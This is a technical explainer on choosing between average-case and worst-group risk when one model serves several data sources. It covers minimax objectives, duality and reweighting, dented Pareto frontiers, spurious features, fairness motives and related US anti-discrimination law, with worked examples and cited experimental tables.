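# Worst-group and average-case risk when one model learns from several sources

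## The two objectives and why the choice between them matters

Machine-learning models often learn from data from several sources. For example, a hospital network pools the records of its member hospitals, and a chatbot company pools text in dozens of languages. One model then has to serve all of the sources, and its developer has to choose a measure of success. The usual measure is the average loss over all the data, where loss is a measure of how far the model's output is from the right answer. The main alternative is the loss on the source the model serves worst. The two measures can favour different models. Standard training code minimises the average loss, so developers get that objective unless they deliberately choose another.

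### The set-up

Suppose there are $k$ groups. A group can be a hospital, a language, a task or a demographic group, and the mathematics is the same for all of them. Each group $i$ has its own probability distribution $D_i$ over examples, where an example $z$ is an input together with its correct label. The loss $\ell(f,z)$ of a model $f$ on an example is never negative. It might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, or the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label. The *group risk* is the expected loss on one group:

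$$R_i(f)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_i}[\ell(f,z)].$$

Every model therefore has $k$ risks, and ranking two models means boiling $k$ numbers down to one. The *mixture risk* does this with fixed non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that sum to one, and the *worst-group risk* takes the largest:

$$R_w(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(f),\qquad R_{\max}(f)=\max_{i} R_i(f).$$

A *minimax* model is one that makes $R_{\max}$ as small as the chosen kind of model allows.

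The standard training procedure, *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled training examples. If group $i$ supplies $n_i$ of the $n$ examples, ERM minimises the training-set version of the mixture risk with $w_i=n_i/n$. Nobody has to choose these weights, since they depend only on how much data each source happened to supply. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) studies clinical models in which a group is the set of patients who had the same combination of tests. The ERM weights then reflect how often doctors ordered each combination while the hospital was gathering data, which is a questionable basis for a medical objective.

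A developer can also set the weights by hand. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a population that is 90% one group. A weight of 0.9 on that group is natural, but a planner who does not want it to overshadow the smaller group can choose 0.5. They also separate a group's weight in the objective, which expresses how much its errors matter, from its share of the sample, which determines how much information there is about it.

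### How much an average can hide

Because no loss is negative, each term $w_iR_i(f)$ is at most the whole sum. Dividing by the weight gives

$$R_i(f)\le \frac{R_w(f)}{w_i}.$$

Even when the average risk is low, a group's risk can be as high as the average divided by the group's weight. A group reaches this bound when every other group has zero risk. The bound is twice the average for a group with weight 0.5 and 100 times the average for a group with weight 0.01.

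For example, two groups might make up 90% and 10% of the data. Model A is right on 99% of the large group and 59% of the small one, so its average accuracy is $0.9\times 99+0.1\times 59=95\%$. Model B is right on 94% of each. A's average accuracy is one point higher than B's, but its worst-group accuracy is 35 points lower. Given A's average error of 5%, the bound shows only that its error on the small group is at most 50%.

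Gaps of this size occur in real networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned standard networks with ERM on three datasets and measured test accuracy separately on each group. On Waterbirds, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, where the task is telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs that may agree or contradict, they were 82.5% and 65.7%. The researchers chose the groups to expose a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in most of the data but misleads in some groups, so these tests are harder than an arbitrary split would be. Average accuracy can stay high even when a model fails on a group, because the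 group may be very small. Blond men, the smallest CelebA group, make up 1,387 of 162,770 training examples, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than one point of average accuracy.

### Why the worst group stands for every mixture

Suppose that the people who will use the model come from the $k$ groups in unknown proportions $\lambda=(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k)$. The set of all possible proportions is the *probability simplex*: a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three, always with one corner per group. The model's risk on such a population is $\sum_i\lambda_iR_i(f)$. For a given model this is a weighted average of $k$ fixed numbers. It cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight sits on the worst-served group. So

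$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_iR_i(f)=\max_i R_i(f).$$

A model's expected loss on a mixture of groups is linear in the mixture proportions, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization* (Zhou and Bassily, 2024) uses this fact to rewrite the worst-group problem as a problem over mixtures, while Sagawa and colleagues start from all mixtures and arrive at the worst group. Minimising worst-group risk is therefore the same as minimising the highest risk over all possible mixtures of the groups. If a model's worst-group risk is 0.2, its expected loss is at most 0.2 whatever the proportions.

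### The first motive: nobody knows the mixture in advance

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh gave a clear early explanation of why the choice of objective matters in *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019). In federated learning, a central server trains one model on data that stay on many clients, typically phones. The usual method weights each client by its share of the examples, and Mohri and colleagues question whether the resulting mixture is the right target. Whether a phone takes part in training depends on factors such as charging and connectivity, which have little to do with who will use the model. In their example, training draws mainly on expensive phones, where 70% of users are technical people, while most phones belong to a population that is 5% technical.

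Mohri and colleagues propose minimising the *agnostic loss*, the largest risk over a set $\Lambda$ of possible mixtures. If $\Lambda$ is the whole simplex, this is the worst-group risk. A developer who knows something about future proportions can use a smaller set, and one who knows them exactly can use them as the weights instead of minimising a worst case. The guarantee covers only changes in the proportions. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its $D_i$ changes, and there may be no reweighting of the old groups that reproduces the new data. For losses of at most $M$, the learning guarantee then gains an extra term, $M$ times the distance from the new distribution to the nearest mixture in the set.

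They also prove that more data does not close the gap between the two objectives. Suppose two clients supply equal amounts of data. The label is always 1 for client A and a fair coin flip for client B, and the inputs do not reveal which client an example came from. Three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so pooled training predicts 1 with probability 3/4. Under the logarithmic loss, A's expected loss is $\log\frac{4}{3}\approx 0.29$ and B's is $\log\frac{4}{\sqrt3}\approx 0.84$. The minimax model predicts 1 with probability 1/2, which gives each client an expected loss of $\log 2\approx 0.69$. It lowers the worst loss by about 0.14, however large the sample, but more than doubles A's loss.

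In a similar experiment, they used census data to predict whether a person earns over \$50,000. The two groups are the 413 people in the training set with a doctorate and the 32,148 without. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs of a logistic regression.

| Training objective | Overall | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on doctorates only | 53.4 | 73.6 | 53.1 |
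| Loss on non-doctorates only | 82.2 | 69.5 | 82.3 |
| Pooled data (ERM) | 82.1 | 69.6 | 82.2 |
| Agnostic loss (worst group) | 80.1 | 71.5 | 80.2 |

The agnostic model is 1.9 points more accurate on doctorate holders and 2.0 points less accurate on everyone else. Among 10,000 people with the same mix as the training data, that comes to about two more correct predictions for doctorate holders and about 200 more errors for the rest. The agnostic model is more accurate overall only where doctorate holders make up more than about half of the population. Few populations would shift that far, so a developer who trains for the worst group in a case like this one seems to need a reason other than protection against population shift.

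### The second motive: fairness between groups

That other reason is usually fairness. No group should get a bad model so that the others can have a slightly better one. Mohri and colleagues call this aim "good-intent fairness" and define the groups by a protected attribute such as race or gender. They acknowledge that worst-group training can correct a procedure that neglects a group but does not remove bias in the labels. If employers underpaid women in the years the data cover, a model that predicts women's salaries accurately will reproduce the underpayment.

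A common rival idea of fairness is to equalize error rates across groups. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) object in *Minimax Group Fairness* that this can require raising the error on an easy group without helping the hard one, which is known as *levelling down*. They have in mind uses such as predicting which children are at risk of harm at home, where nearly everyone the model serves is disadvantaged and extra errors help nobody. A minimax model avoids this because, if some model has the same error $e$ on every group, the minimax model's largest group error is at most $e$, so no group does worse than under equality.

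Some groups still do much worse under the minimax rule, including Client A in the coin-flip example and the people without doctorates. The rule only ensures that no group ends up worse off than the worst-served group has to be. Whether the better-served groups should accept such losses is a moral question, to be decided together with how much average performance to give up.

Concerns about distribution shift and fairness lead to the same formula but to different choices about which groups and mixtures to consider. Someone worried about shift can drop a group that will never appear in use, or consider only plausible mixtures. Small size is not a valid reason to drop a group when the concern is fairness, because small groups already have little influence on the average.

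### Why not train one model per group?

Training a separate model for each group would remove the conflict. In the census table, the model trained on only 413 doctorate holders beats both shared models on doctorate holders, and the model trained on everyone else does best on everyone else. Anyone who can tell the groups apart when the model is in use, and is allowed to act on that information, should at least try separate models before trading one group's performance against another's.

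Scarce data is the most common obstacle to training a separate model for each group. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's risk as falling with both the number of examples from that group and the total number from all groups, so a small group benefits from the other groups' data. In the clinical work of Konti and colleagues, some groups cannot train a good model on their own, and each extra model adds to the cost of monitoring and maintenance. *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification* (2018) warns that separate models will overfit minority groups, but reports that they outperformed a single shared model in its own experiments.

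Often the group is unknown when the model is in use. Sagawa and colleagues assume that group labels are available for the training data but not at test time, and *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) makes the same assumption. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) calculates how much not knowing the group raises the worst-group error in a simple case with two groups. One feature, of strength $\mu_c$, points towards the right label in both groups. Another, of strength $\mu_s$, points towards it in one group and away from it in the other. A single linear classifier cannot get its worst-group error below $\Phi(-\mu_c)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and it reaches that value only by ignoring the second feature. A classifier that knew the group could use both features and reach $\Phi(-\sqrt{\mu_c^2+\mu_s^2})$.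 With both strengths equal to 1, the errors are about 16% and 8%.

The law can also rule out separate models. Fallah and colleagues point to two US statutes: the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which lawyers commonly read as forbidding different predictive models for different groups of borrowers, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulation under the credit statute, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law provides otherwise. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided that it does not count against elderly applicants. For hiring, the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2* makes it unlawful to adjust employment test scores, or to apply different cutoffs, by race, colour,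 religion, sex or national origin.

According to Diana and colleagues, one advantage of minimax training is that the finished model does not need the protected attribute as an input. The method also works when groups overlap, such as women and members of an ethnic minority, whereas training one model per group would leave some people with two models. However, training requires group labels, so a lender that is not allowed to collect an attribute cannot group its data by it.

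In April 2026, the CFPB decided to stop using disparate impact, meaning statistical evidence of unintended discrimination, under the credit statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The ban on using group membership as an input remains, so US lenders have much the same reason as before to keep a single model, but less reason under this statute to check how it treats each group. Title VII still allows disparate-impact claims in hiring.

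### Pareto frontier, regret and interpolation

When one model must serve every group, the models worth considering are those on the *Pareto frontier*, where no group can do better without another doing worse. A model that minimises a mixture risk with positive weights on every group is always on it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves this by contradiction. If another model were at least as good for every group and better for one, its weighted average risk would be lower, so the first model would not be the minimiser. Moving from the true average-risk minimiser to a model with different group risks therefore always raises the risk for at least one group. Models fitted to finite data can miss the frontier, in which case some group's risk can be lowered without raising another's. A minimax model can also miss it, because several models may have the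 same worst-group risk but differ on the other groups. Diana and colleagues break such ties by choosing the model with the lowest overall error.

*Regret*, or excess risk, is a group's risk minus the lowest risk that the same kind of model could reach on that group alone. In the coin-flip example, no model can reduce client B's risk below 0.69, so the minimax model has no regret on B. It has a regret of 0.69 on A, whose labels are perfectly predictable. Konti and colleagues note that replacing risk with regret makes no difference to ERM, because it subtracts the same constant from every model's average risk. However, the replacement can change which group is worst.

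A model *interpolates* when it fits every training example, so that every group's training loss is near zero. It is then close to optimal on the training data under both objectives. For example, the ERM networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained had at least 99.9% training accuracy on even the worst group, and showed large gaps between groups only on new data.

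## When the average and the worst group call for different models

A developer has to choose between average and worst-group risk only if minimizing each one leads to a different model. To see when that happens, suppose for now that data are unlimited, so the developer knows every group's risk exactly. Any gap between groups then comes from the task and the kind of model, not from small samples.

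With two groups, each model is a point on a graph with $R_1$ on the horizontal axis and $R_2$ on the vertical. The Pareto frontier is the lower-left edge of the region the chosen kind of model can reach. Models with equal mixture risk lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Minimising the mixture risk means sliding that line towards the origin until it is about to leave the region. Models with equal worst-group risk lie on the top and right sides of a square with one corner at the origin. Minimising worst-group risk means shrinking the square until it is about to lose contact with the region. The shape of the frontier determines whether the line and the square last touch the region at the same point.

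### One model is best for every group

Suppose some model $f^*$ has the lowest possible risk on every group at once. The frontier is then a single point, and $f^*$ minimises both every mixture risk and the worst-group risk. If all the weights are positive, a model that does worse than $f^*$ on one group has a higher weighted average risk, because it cannot beat $f^*$ on another group to compensate. ERM therefore also solves the worst-group problem, however unequal the group sizes. If a group has zero weight, a model can do badly on it without raising the weighted average.

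Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, work out when this happens for a model flexible enough to represent any function. They consider the logarithmic loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. For both, the predictor that minimises the mixture risk is

$$h_w(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)\,p_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)},$$

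where $p_i(x)$ is how common the input $x$ is in group $i$, and $p_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ for that input in that group. The formula averages the groups' own best predictions. A group counts for more if it has a larger weight or if the input is more typical of it. Each group's risk is the lowest risk possible for that group plus a penalty, which grows with the distance between its own best prediction and the average.

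There is no penalty if each input implies the same thing in every group. Two hospitals may see patients of very different ages, but if the same test results imply the same chance of disease at both, one model is best for both. There is also no penalty if the input shows which group it came from. Finnish and Thai sentences need different treatment, but a flexible enough model can detect the language and behave like two separate models. In both situations, one group may still have a higher risk because its labels are noisier, and no choice of weights would change that.

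Mohri and colleagues' coin-flip example meets neither condition, which is why its two clients are in conflict.

Real models cannot represent every function, so capacity matters too. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) study a simple network with $k$ regression tasks on the same inputs. A shared linear layer turns each input into $q$ numbers, and each task has its own linear output on top. Every task can reach its own best loss at the same time if $q$ is at least $k$, but a smaller $q$ can force trade-offs between tasks. They also prove that a standard non-linear network with one hidden layer of $nk$ units can perfectly fit $n$ training examples of all $k$ tasks.

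When data are limited, a model can fit its training examples well and still have a high risk. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Small Towers Make Big Differences*, trained networks on two artificial regression tasks that shared some structure. As they added layers, the best available trade-offs between the tasks on test data first improved and then got worse. They suggest that a very large network loses some of the benefit of learning one representation for both tasks.

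### Conflicts that the right weights can settle

Capacity cannot remove a conflict when a model has to give one answer where the groups need different ones. Take the simplest such case. The model outputs a single number $t$, the right answer is 0 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, and the loss is the squared error:

$$R_1(t)=t^2,\qquad R_2(t)=(t-1)^2.$$

If group 1 has risk $R_1=t^2$ and weight 0.9, and group 2 has risk $R_2=(t-1)^2$ and weight 0.1, the mixture risk is $0.9t^2+0.1(t-1)^2$. It is lowest at $t=0.1$, where the group risks are 0.01 and 0.81 and the mixture risk is 0.09. Between 0 and 1, raising $t$ increases $R_1$ and lowers $R_2$, so the worst-group risk is lowest where the two are equal, at $t=0.5$, where both are 0.25. Moving from $t=0.1$ to $t=0.5$ cuts group 2's risk by 0.56 and raises group 1's by only 0.24, but the mixture risk rises from 0.09 to 0.25 because group 1 has nine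 times the weight.

The same trade-off appears in networks of unlimited size. Wang and colleagues show that when two tasks share every parameter, including the output, the square roots of their squared-error losses add up to a constant on the frontier. The constant depends on how far apart the tasks' labels are. In the example above, $\sqrt{R_1}+\sqrt{R_2}=t+(1-t)=1$.

How much the larger group dominates depends on the loss. With absolute error in place of squared error, the risks are $t$ and $1-t$, and the mixture risk is $0.1+0.8t$. This is lowest at $t=0$, the optimum for group 1 alone. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) gives a similar example of median estimation, where the minority is 10% of the population and ERM returns the majority's value.

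#### Why suitable weights exist

In the squared-error example, minimizing a mixture risk with different weights would have given the minimax model. If group 1 has weight $\lambda$ and group 2 has weight $1-\lambda$, the mixture risk is lowest at $t=1-\lambda$, so equal weights give the minimax model, $t=0.5$. Equal weights also make the lowest achievable mixture risk, $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, as large as possible.

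This holds much more widely. For any weights $\lambda$, write $V(\lambda)$ for the lowest mixture risk that any allowed model can reach. An average is never above the maximum, so $V(\lambda)$ is never above the minimax risk, $V^*$. The two can meet if the problem is *convex*. This means that a blend of two allowed models is also an allowed model, and that its risk on each group is at most the same blend of their two risks. Under convexity and some mild technical conditions,

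$$\max_{\lambda}V(\lambda)=V^*.$$

This is an instance of *duality*, in which a minimisation problem and a related maximisation problem have the same value. Let $\lambda^*$ be weights that reach the maximum, and let $f^*$ be a minimax model. Then

$$V^*=V(\lambda^*)\le\sum_i\lambda_i^*R_i(f^*)\le\max_iR_i(f^*)=V^*.$$

The first and last terms are equal, so every term between them has the same value. Therefore, $f^*$ minimises the mixture risk with weights $\lambda^*$, and only the groups with the highest risk under $f^*$ have positive weight. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist when the loss is continuous and convex in the model's parameters.

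The loss is convex in the model's parameters for linear regression with squared error and logistic regression with logarithmic loss, but not for neural networks. Martinez and colleagues instead blend the predicted probabilities of two models. They argue that this makes neural networks a convex class, because a large enough network can approximate the average of any two others. If so, every model on the frontier can be reached with some set of group weights. However, gradient descent may not find these models, even if a network can represent them.

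*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) illustrates the convex case with a linear classifier trained on a majority and a minority group. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly. An algorithm that kept raising the weight of whichever group the classifier did worse on produced a linear classifier that got 83% of the majority and 82% of the minority right.

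#### Why the developer does not know the weights in advance

Equal weights gave the minimax model in the squared-error example only because the two groups were mirror images. Suppose group 2's squared errors count four times as much, so that $R_2=4(t-1)^2$. Equal weights now give $t=0.8$, with a risk of 0.64 for group 1 and 0.16 for group 2. The minimax model is $t=2/3$, with a risk of about 0.44 for each group, and it requires a weight of 2/3 on group 1. In the coin-flip example, the model predicts 1 with probability 1/2 only if client A has no weight.

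Martinez and colleagues compared ERM, equal weighting and a search for the minimax weights on the task of predicting from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died.

| Training method | Average accuracy over patients | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Equal weight for each group | 79.4% | 66.8% |
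| Search for minimax weights | 76.2% | 72.6% |

ERM performed particularly badly on patients who died. Equal weighting closed most of the gap, and the search added about six points but lowered average accuracy by about three more. A developer who only balances the groups may therefore get much of the benefit, but not the minimax model.

Finding the right weights is hard even with a formula for the best predictor. Martinez and colleagues note that the worst-group risk, as a function of the weights, can have several local minima. Sagawa and colleagues write that the right weights depend on the minimax model itself, so reweighting is no easier than worst-group training.

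Checking whether a candidate model is minimax is easier than finding a minimax model. If a model minimises a mixture risk with positive weights and has the same risk on every group, it is minimax. Any model with a lower worst-group risk would have a lower risk on every group, and so a lower mixture risk, which contradicts the assumption that the first model minimises it. This test doesn't require convexity, but a minimax model can fail it because its risks may differ between groups.

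Even in the convex case, the right weights may not determine a single model. With absolute error and equal weights, every $t$ between 0 and 1 has a mixture risk of 0.5, so a training run could stop at any of them. Developers also usually care about classification error, which is not convex, and train on a convex substitute. Diana and colleagues found that their reweighting method performed excellently when they could solve each weighted problem exactly, as in linear regression. They call the method "a principled heuristic" when a substitute loss replaces classification error.

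### Conflicts that no weights can settle

Suppose a developer can choose among three classifiers, A, B and C. The last row of the table describes a policy of choosing A or B with equal probability for each case.

| Classifier | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A or B at random | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

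C is the best single classifier for the worse-off group and is on the Pareto frontier, but no weighting of the groups selects it. If group 1 has weight $w$, the mixture risk is $0.5-0.4w$ for A and $0.1+0.4w$ for B. These add up to 0.6, so at least one is 0.3 or less, whereas C's mixture risk is always 0.35. A developer who tried every weighting would see only A and B, and might conclude that no single classifier can get below 50% error on the worse-off group.

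On the graph, C is in a dent in the frontier, above the straight line from A to B, so a line sliding towards the origin last touches the frontier at A or B. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) explains that the straight contours of a weighted sum cannot be tangent to such a dent, whereas the contours of a maximum have a sharp corner that can touch a frontier of any shape. Trying every weighting will therefore still miss some Pareto-optimal models, as *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Learning* (2025) also notes.

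In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem on an artificial example with a dented frontier. They could not trace the frontier with 100 random weightings, but ten runs of their own method, which restricts each run to a different range of trade-offs, produced solutions spread widely along it. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a case with one parameter and two data points in which the minimax model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

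#### Randomising between models

The random policy in the table has lower risk than C on both groups. Hu and colleagues recommend randomizing in general, because the expected risk of a random choice between two models is the average of their risks, weighted by the probability of choosing each. Randomizing between A and B can therefore reach every point on the line between them, which fills in the dent. Once the developer allows random choices, duality holds again, with the minimax risk and the highest value of $V(\lambda)$ both equal to 0.3.

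Randomising has a drawback in medicine or lending, where two people with identical records could get different decisions. It is also hard in general to turn the random policy into a fixed classifier that performs as well.

With a convex loss, the developer can often average the two models' predictions instead of randomising, and each group's risk will be no higher than under the random choice. This does not work for counts of errors. Where A predicts yes and B predicts no, the average is a tie, and breaking it one way or the other may not give either group an error of 0.3. Dents can therefore appear when the measure is classification error, or when the model is too small to represent the average of two others.

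### What still holds without convexity

Gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a *local minimum*, a model that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Słowik and Bottou investigate how the two objectives are related at such points. They subtract a constant $r_i$ from each group's risk and minimise

$$\max_i\{R_i(\theta)-r_i\},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. They call the $r_i$ calibration coefficients. If all of them are zero, the objective is the worst-group risk. If each is the lowest risk that the model could reach on that group alone, it is the worst regret.

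Their Theorem 1 applies to a finite number of groups whose risks are differentiable. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of this objective, there are non-negative weights $\lambda_i$, summing to one, for which

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla R_i(\theta^*)=0.$$

$\theta^*$ is a *stationary point* of some mixture risk, meaning that the slope of that risk is zero there. The proof is by contradiction. If no weighted average of the group gradients were zero, one of them would be closest to zero, and a small step in the opposite direction would lower every group's risk at once. Then $\theta^*$ would not be a local minimum.

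Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that if $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of any mixture risk, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated objective with $r_i=R_i(\theta^*)$. With those constants, the objective is zero at $\theta^*$. A nearby model with a negative value would have a lower risk than $\theta^*$ on every group, and therefore a lower mixture risk, which is impossible because $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of that risk.

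For convex losses, every stationary point is a global minimum, so by the two theorems, averaging and calibrated worst-group training are equivalent. Theorem 3 does little to justify a model, though, because the constants come from that same model. In the squared-error example, the average-risk model $t=0.1$ is optimal if the constants are 0.01 and 0.81, which means accepting a risk of 0.81 for group 2. Słowik and Bottou similarly argue that setting the constants means deciding which combination of group risks is acceptable, and they expect people to disagree about that.

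Theorem 1 also promises less than it might appear to, because a stationary point can be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two curves,

$$C_1(\theta)=\tanh(1+\theta)+\varepsilon\theta^2,\qquad C_2(\theta)=\tanh(1-\theta)+\varepsilon\theta^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number. (The curves can go below zero, but adding 1 to both would fix that without changing the argument.) The larger of the two is lowest at $\theta=0$, where both are about 0.76. The slopes there are equal and opposite, so $\theta=0$ is a stationary point of the equally weighted average, as Theorem 1 requires. But both curves bend downwards at that point, so their average has a local maximum there. Gradient descent on the average would move away after the slightest disturbance. At $\theta=2$, ignoring the tiny $\varepsilon$ terms, the average has fallen to about 0.12 while $C_1$ has risen to nearly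 1. Other weights do not help, since any mixture of the two curves also bends downwards at zero.

When the frontier has a dent, gradually raising the weight on the worse-served group may hardly change the model at first, then cause a jump to one that favours that group at the expense of the other. Słowik and Bottou read such a jump as a sign that the two goals are incompatible, or that the model is too small to meet both. A jump doesn't prove that the frontier has a dent, because a straight frontier can also cause one, as with absolute error.

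They expect the problem to disappear in networks with far more parameters than necessary, because training tends to pass through regions where the loss is almost flat in most directions and curves upwards in a few. They acknowledge that this argument needs more evidence and a formal treatment.

### Shared networks that are too small

In small networks, dents in the frontier also occur outside hand-made examples. Hu and colleagues ask whether weighted sums can reach every point on the frontier of their linear network when its shared layer has fewer numbers, $q$, than there are tasks, $k$. They answer this for the two extremes, $q=1$ and $q=k-1$.

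With $q=1$, the shared layer reduces each input to one number, and every task must base its prediction on that number. Weighted sums can reach the whole frontier if, after fitting the best linear predictions for each task separately, we can reverse the signs of some tasks' predictions so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Reversing a sign is harmless because each task's own output can undo it. This is always possible with two tasks, but not with three that are all negatively correlated with one another, because reversing one leaves the other two negatively correlated. The condition for $q=k-1$ is similar but applies to the inverse of the matrix of similarities between tasks.

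Hu and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient. They also prove that the conditions are necessary, though with more than three tasks this requires some extra assumptions about the shape of the frontier. When the conditions fail, the frontier is made up of several curved surfaces, and weighted sums miss points where the surfaces meet at an angle, because each surface would require different weights there. Weighted sums can still find the best model for any one task, but they tend to miss the balanced models that someone worried about the worst-served task would want.

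The conditions rarely hold by chance. If the tasks' best predictions are independent random draws from a symmetric distribution, the probability that the $q=1$ condition holds falls exponentially with the number of tasks. Checking the condition for real tasks takes little computation, since the number of steps is proportional to $k^2$.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory by training models with a shared layer of width one to predict the forces at three joints of a robot arm. They fitted 100,000 models, each with random weights on the three tasks. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the frontier, where models do well on one or two tasks and badly on the rest. Two methods that combine the tasks' gradients at each step, instead of fixing the weights in advance, produced balanced models in the middle of the frontier.

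That is good evidence that the gap exists, but a linear network with a shared layer of width one has about as little capacity as a network can have. The theory also assumes that all tasks have the same inputs, and Hu and colleagues do not know whether it extends to non-linear networks.

Results from larger networks are more favourable to weighted sums. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which plain weighted sums matched or beat specialised multi-task methods, and describes the cost of finding good weights as the main open problem. These findings are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, because large networks may have frontiers with few dents, and a comparison based on average performance would not reveal a missing balanced model. For a large network, it seems reasonable to try different weights first and to suspect a dent only if no weighting gives an acceptable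 compromise.

The specialised methods look for a direction that improves every task and stop when there is none. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that in a non-convex model the stopping point may not be on the true frontier. Even if it is, the model may perform unacceptably on a critical task.

### A worked case with a spurious feature

Spurious features are the best-known source of conflict between average and worst-group performance. The two-feature model from *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* again serves as an example. Here, the minority is the group that the spurious feature misleads. The two labels are equally common, and the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The reliable feature has a mean of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label, and the spurious one has a mean of $+2$ or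 $-2$.

A linear classifier gives weight $a$ to the spurious feature and $b$ to the reliable one, and predicts the label from the sign of the weighted sum. Its errors are

$$R_{\text{maj}}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b+2a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right),\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b-2a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table compares three classifiers for a population that is 95% majority and 5% minority.

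| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features weighted by strength ($a=2$, $b=1$) | 1.3% | 91% | 5.8% |
| Lowest average error ($a\approx0.89$, $b=1$) | 1.9% | 72% | 5.4% |
| Reliable feature only ($a=0$, $b=1$) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The classifier that weights both features by their strength is ideal for the majority but does much worse than guessing on the minority. Its average error is still about ten points lower than that of the classifier that drops the spurious feature. Dropping the feature gives a lower average error only if the minority exceeds about 16% of the population.

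A classifier that relies less on the spurious feature than weighting by strength would does slightly better on average, although it still gets 72% of the minority wrong. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) derives the general form of the linear classifier with the best average performance for normally distributed groups. This classifier treats the spurious and the reliable features each as it would on their own, except for a factor that sets their relative importance. The factor depends on the groups' proportions and is a little under half in the example.

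The formulas show why the minimax classifier drops the spurious feature. The group with the higher error is the one with the smaller of the two fractions in the formulas, and the smaller fraction is

$$\frac{b-2|a|}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\le 1.$$

It equals 1 only if $a=0$ and $b$ is positive, so no linear classifier has a worst-group error below the 15.9% in the table.

Suitable weights exist here even though classification error is not convex, since non-convexity can prevent such weights from existing but does not always do so. If the two groups have equal weight, the spurious feature is right half the time and carries no information about the label. The best classifier for that mixture uses only the reliable feature and has the same error on both groups, so it passes the test for a minimax model given earlier. The argument also covers non-linear classifiers, so a more flexible model would not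 remove the conflict. Giving the model each example's group as an input would remove it, and would cut the error to 1.3% on both groups.

A model can have a high error on the minority even when another model is best for both groups. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first two inputs are the same or different. The third input matches the label except in a small fraction $\lambda$ of cases, which form the minority. A model that copies the third input has an average accuracy of $1-\lambda$ and gets every minority example wrong. A network that compares the first two inputs is always right for both groups, so the frontier is a single point. Even so, the paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, favours the shortcut of copying the third input.

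To find out which situation they are in, developers can start by training the same kind of model separately for each group, as Słowik and Bottou recommend. If a group does badly even then, no weighting will fix this, and the group needs better data or a better model. If every group does well alone but one does badly in the shared model, developers can then raise that group's weight in stages and record every group's risk at each stage. If the group improves and the others' risks stay the same, the original model was not on the frontier and there was little or no conflict. If the others steadily get worse, the groups do conflict, and the recorded risks show how much the others lose with each improvement. If the model jumps from favouring one group to favouring another, developers can try a larger model, a method that minimises the worst-group risk directly, or a random choice between the two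 models.

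## Choosing how to measure each group: loss, regret or relative improvement

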